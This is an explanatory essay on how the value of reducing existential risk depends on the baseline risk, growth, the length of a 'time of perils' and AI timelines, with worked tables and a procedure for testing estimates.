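Halving the risk is worth the same whatever its starting level. At 20% there is more risk to remove than at 2% but less future to save, and these two effects cancel exactly. If actions instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, they are worth less when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

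The value f × v can still be very large. With 8 billion people alive, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 80 billion years of life. But cutting it by a trillionth is worth only about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

He then tests whether the case would succeed if civilisation grew. In the next table, a century's value stays constant, grows in proportion to time, or grows with the square of time. The entries give the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, measured in centuries of present-day welfare.

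| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth raises the value in every row, but much more when the risk is low. Even cutting the risk in every century by 10% would be worth only 0.56 centuries if the risk started at 20% and value didn't grow. Tarsney and Thorstad both find that the future is worth an enormous amount only if the long-run risk is very low.

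### The time of perils and the role of AI

The usual reply is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, if humanity survives until then. Followers of the astronomer Carl Sagan call the dangerous period the "time of perils", and Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the case for prioritising existential risk that uses this idea. If the period lasts N centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

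f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe)

V(safe) is the value of a future at the lower risk. The second term is the chance that the action saves humanity this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times that value. With a present risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth the following number of centuries:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
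|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them inconclusive.

One reason is that humanity might become wiser. Thorstad objects that even a united world government, the strongest version of this hope, would not be enough. It would have reason to care about everyone, but a large country already contains at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the incentive to prevent extinction by at most 20.

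Another comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Consumption causes the risk in that model, but Thorstad replies that the risks people worry about most come from technology, which can also make safety measures dangerous. For example, the ability to deflect asteroids from Earth could also let someone steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

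People could also settle other planets, but this would mainly protect against natural disasters. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from these at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence. A civilisation spread over many light years might be much safer, but spreading that far could take millennia.

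Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period. The forum entry *Duration of the time of perils* includes it in a list, by the researcher Carl Shulman, of reasons the period might end. AI with the right goals could block threats from AI with the wrong ones, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it happens to reach a stable state, and then to stay there.

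The possibility that AI could make the world safe is the strongest reason to expect a short time of perils, because it explains both why the risk would fall a long way and why it might fall this century. But a stable world could also be a bad one, and AI contributes much of the present danger. Anyone who accepts this argument also needs to estimate how likely AI is to make the world safe.

Suppose AI that arrives before 2100 has a 50% chance of cutting the risk to 0.1% per century from then on, if humanity survives this century. Otherwise, the risk stays at 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 20 centuries if AI makes the world safe and 0.1 if it doesn't. On average, the cut is worth about 8 centuries if q, the chance that AI does not arrive before 2100, is 20%, and about 2 if q is 80%. If AI's chance of making the world safe is 1% instead of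 50%, those figures fall to about 0.26 and 0.14. In this example, the result depends much more on that chance than on q.

### A procedure for testing an estimate

An estimator should first report the result for each branch separately, so that readers can apply their own q. The following example uses invented values for two grants of the same size.

| Grant | Without AI | With AI | q = 20% | q = 50% |
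|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Child health | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The next step is to find the break-even probability. The science grant is better when 10q is greater than 4q + 3(1 − q), that is, when q is above 33%. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting the two totals at a single q, because a reader who puts q anywhere between 15% and 25% can see that the health grant is better without settling on an exact number.

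Inputs that depend on each other should then change together. If q is high because science in general has stagnated, the science grant may be worth only 6 without AI, and its break-even q rises to 60%. Changing only q, to 50%, would therefore favor the science grant, even though the health grant is the better choice once the stagnation is included. The no-AI branch needs its own growth forecast for the same reason. A stricter definition of AI also changes both q and the no-AI branch.

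The date of AI's arrival and the risk of catastrophe are also linked. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that later arrival gives people more time to make superintelligent AI safe, but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers that the AI could reduce, such as synthetic biology.

Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of extinction if it arrives in 10 years and a 10% risk if it arrives in 50. If other dangers add 0.1% a year until AI arrives, the total risk is about 21% with early arrival and 14% with late arrival. If they add 0.5% a year, the totals are 24% and 30%, so early arrival is safer. The two dates are equally risky when other dangers add about 0.3% a year. An estimator who changes the arrival date but keeps the AI risk at 20% would always find early arrival safer.

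Finally, the estimator should say which assumption decides the ranking. They can find it by varying each input, along with any linked inputs, across its plausible range and seeing whether the best option changes. In the table, with q at 20%, the science grant overtakes the health grant if the health grant's value with AI falls below 1.5. That could easily happen if AI is likely to cause extinction. Knowing whether q is 15% or 25% wouldn't help the funder choose, so further research would be more useful if it focused on the risk of extinction.

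For actions aimed at the far future, the assumption that matters most may have little to do with AI timelines. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) finds that if we are completely ignorant about whether the far future will be good or bad, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. Kruus cites evidence that many forecasts become unreliable within about 10 to 30 years, whereas estimates of the future's value often cover 100 million years or more.

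Tarsney thinks it would be an improbable coincidence if good and bad futures balanced exactly, and poor forecasts don't by themselves show that they do. A small imbalance is enough to decide which option is better. One example is the case in which extinction research is worth 47 times as much as the health programme. If a bad far future would be as bad as a good one would be good, the research is the better choice when the chance of a good future is above about 51%, and it does harm on average when that chance is below 50%.
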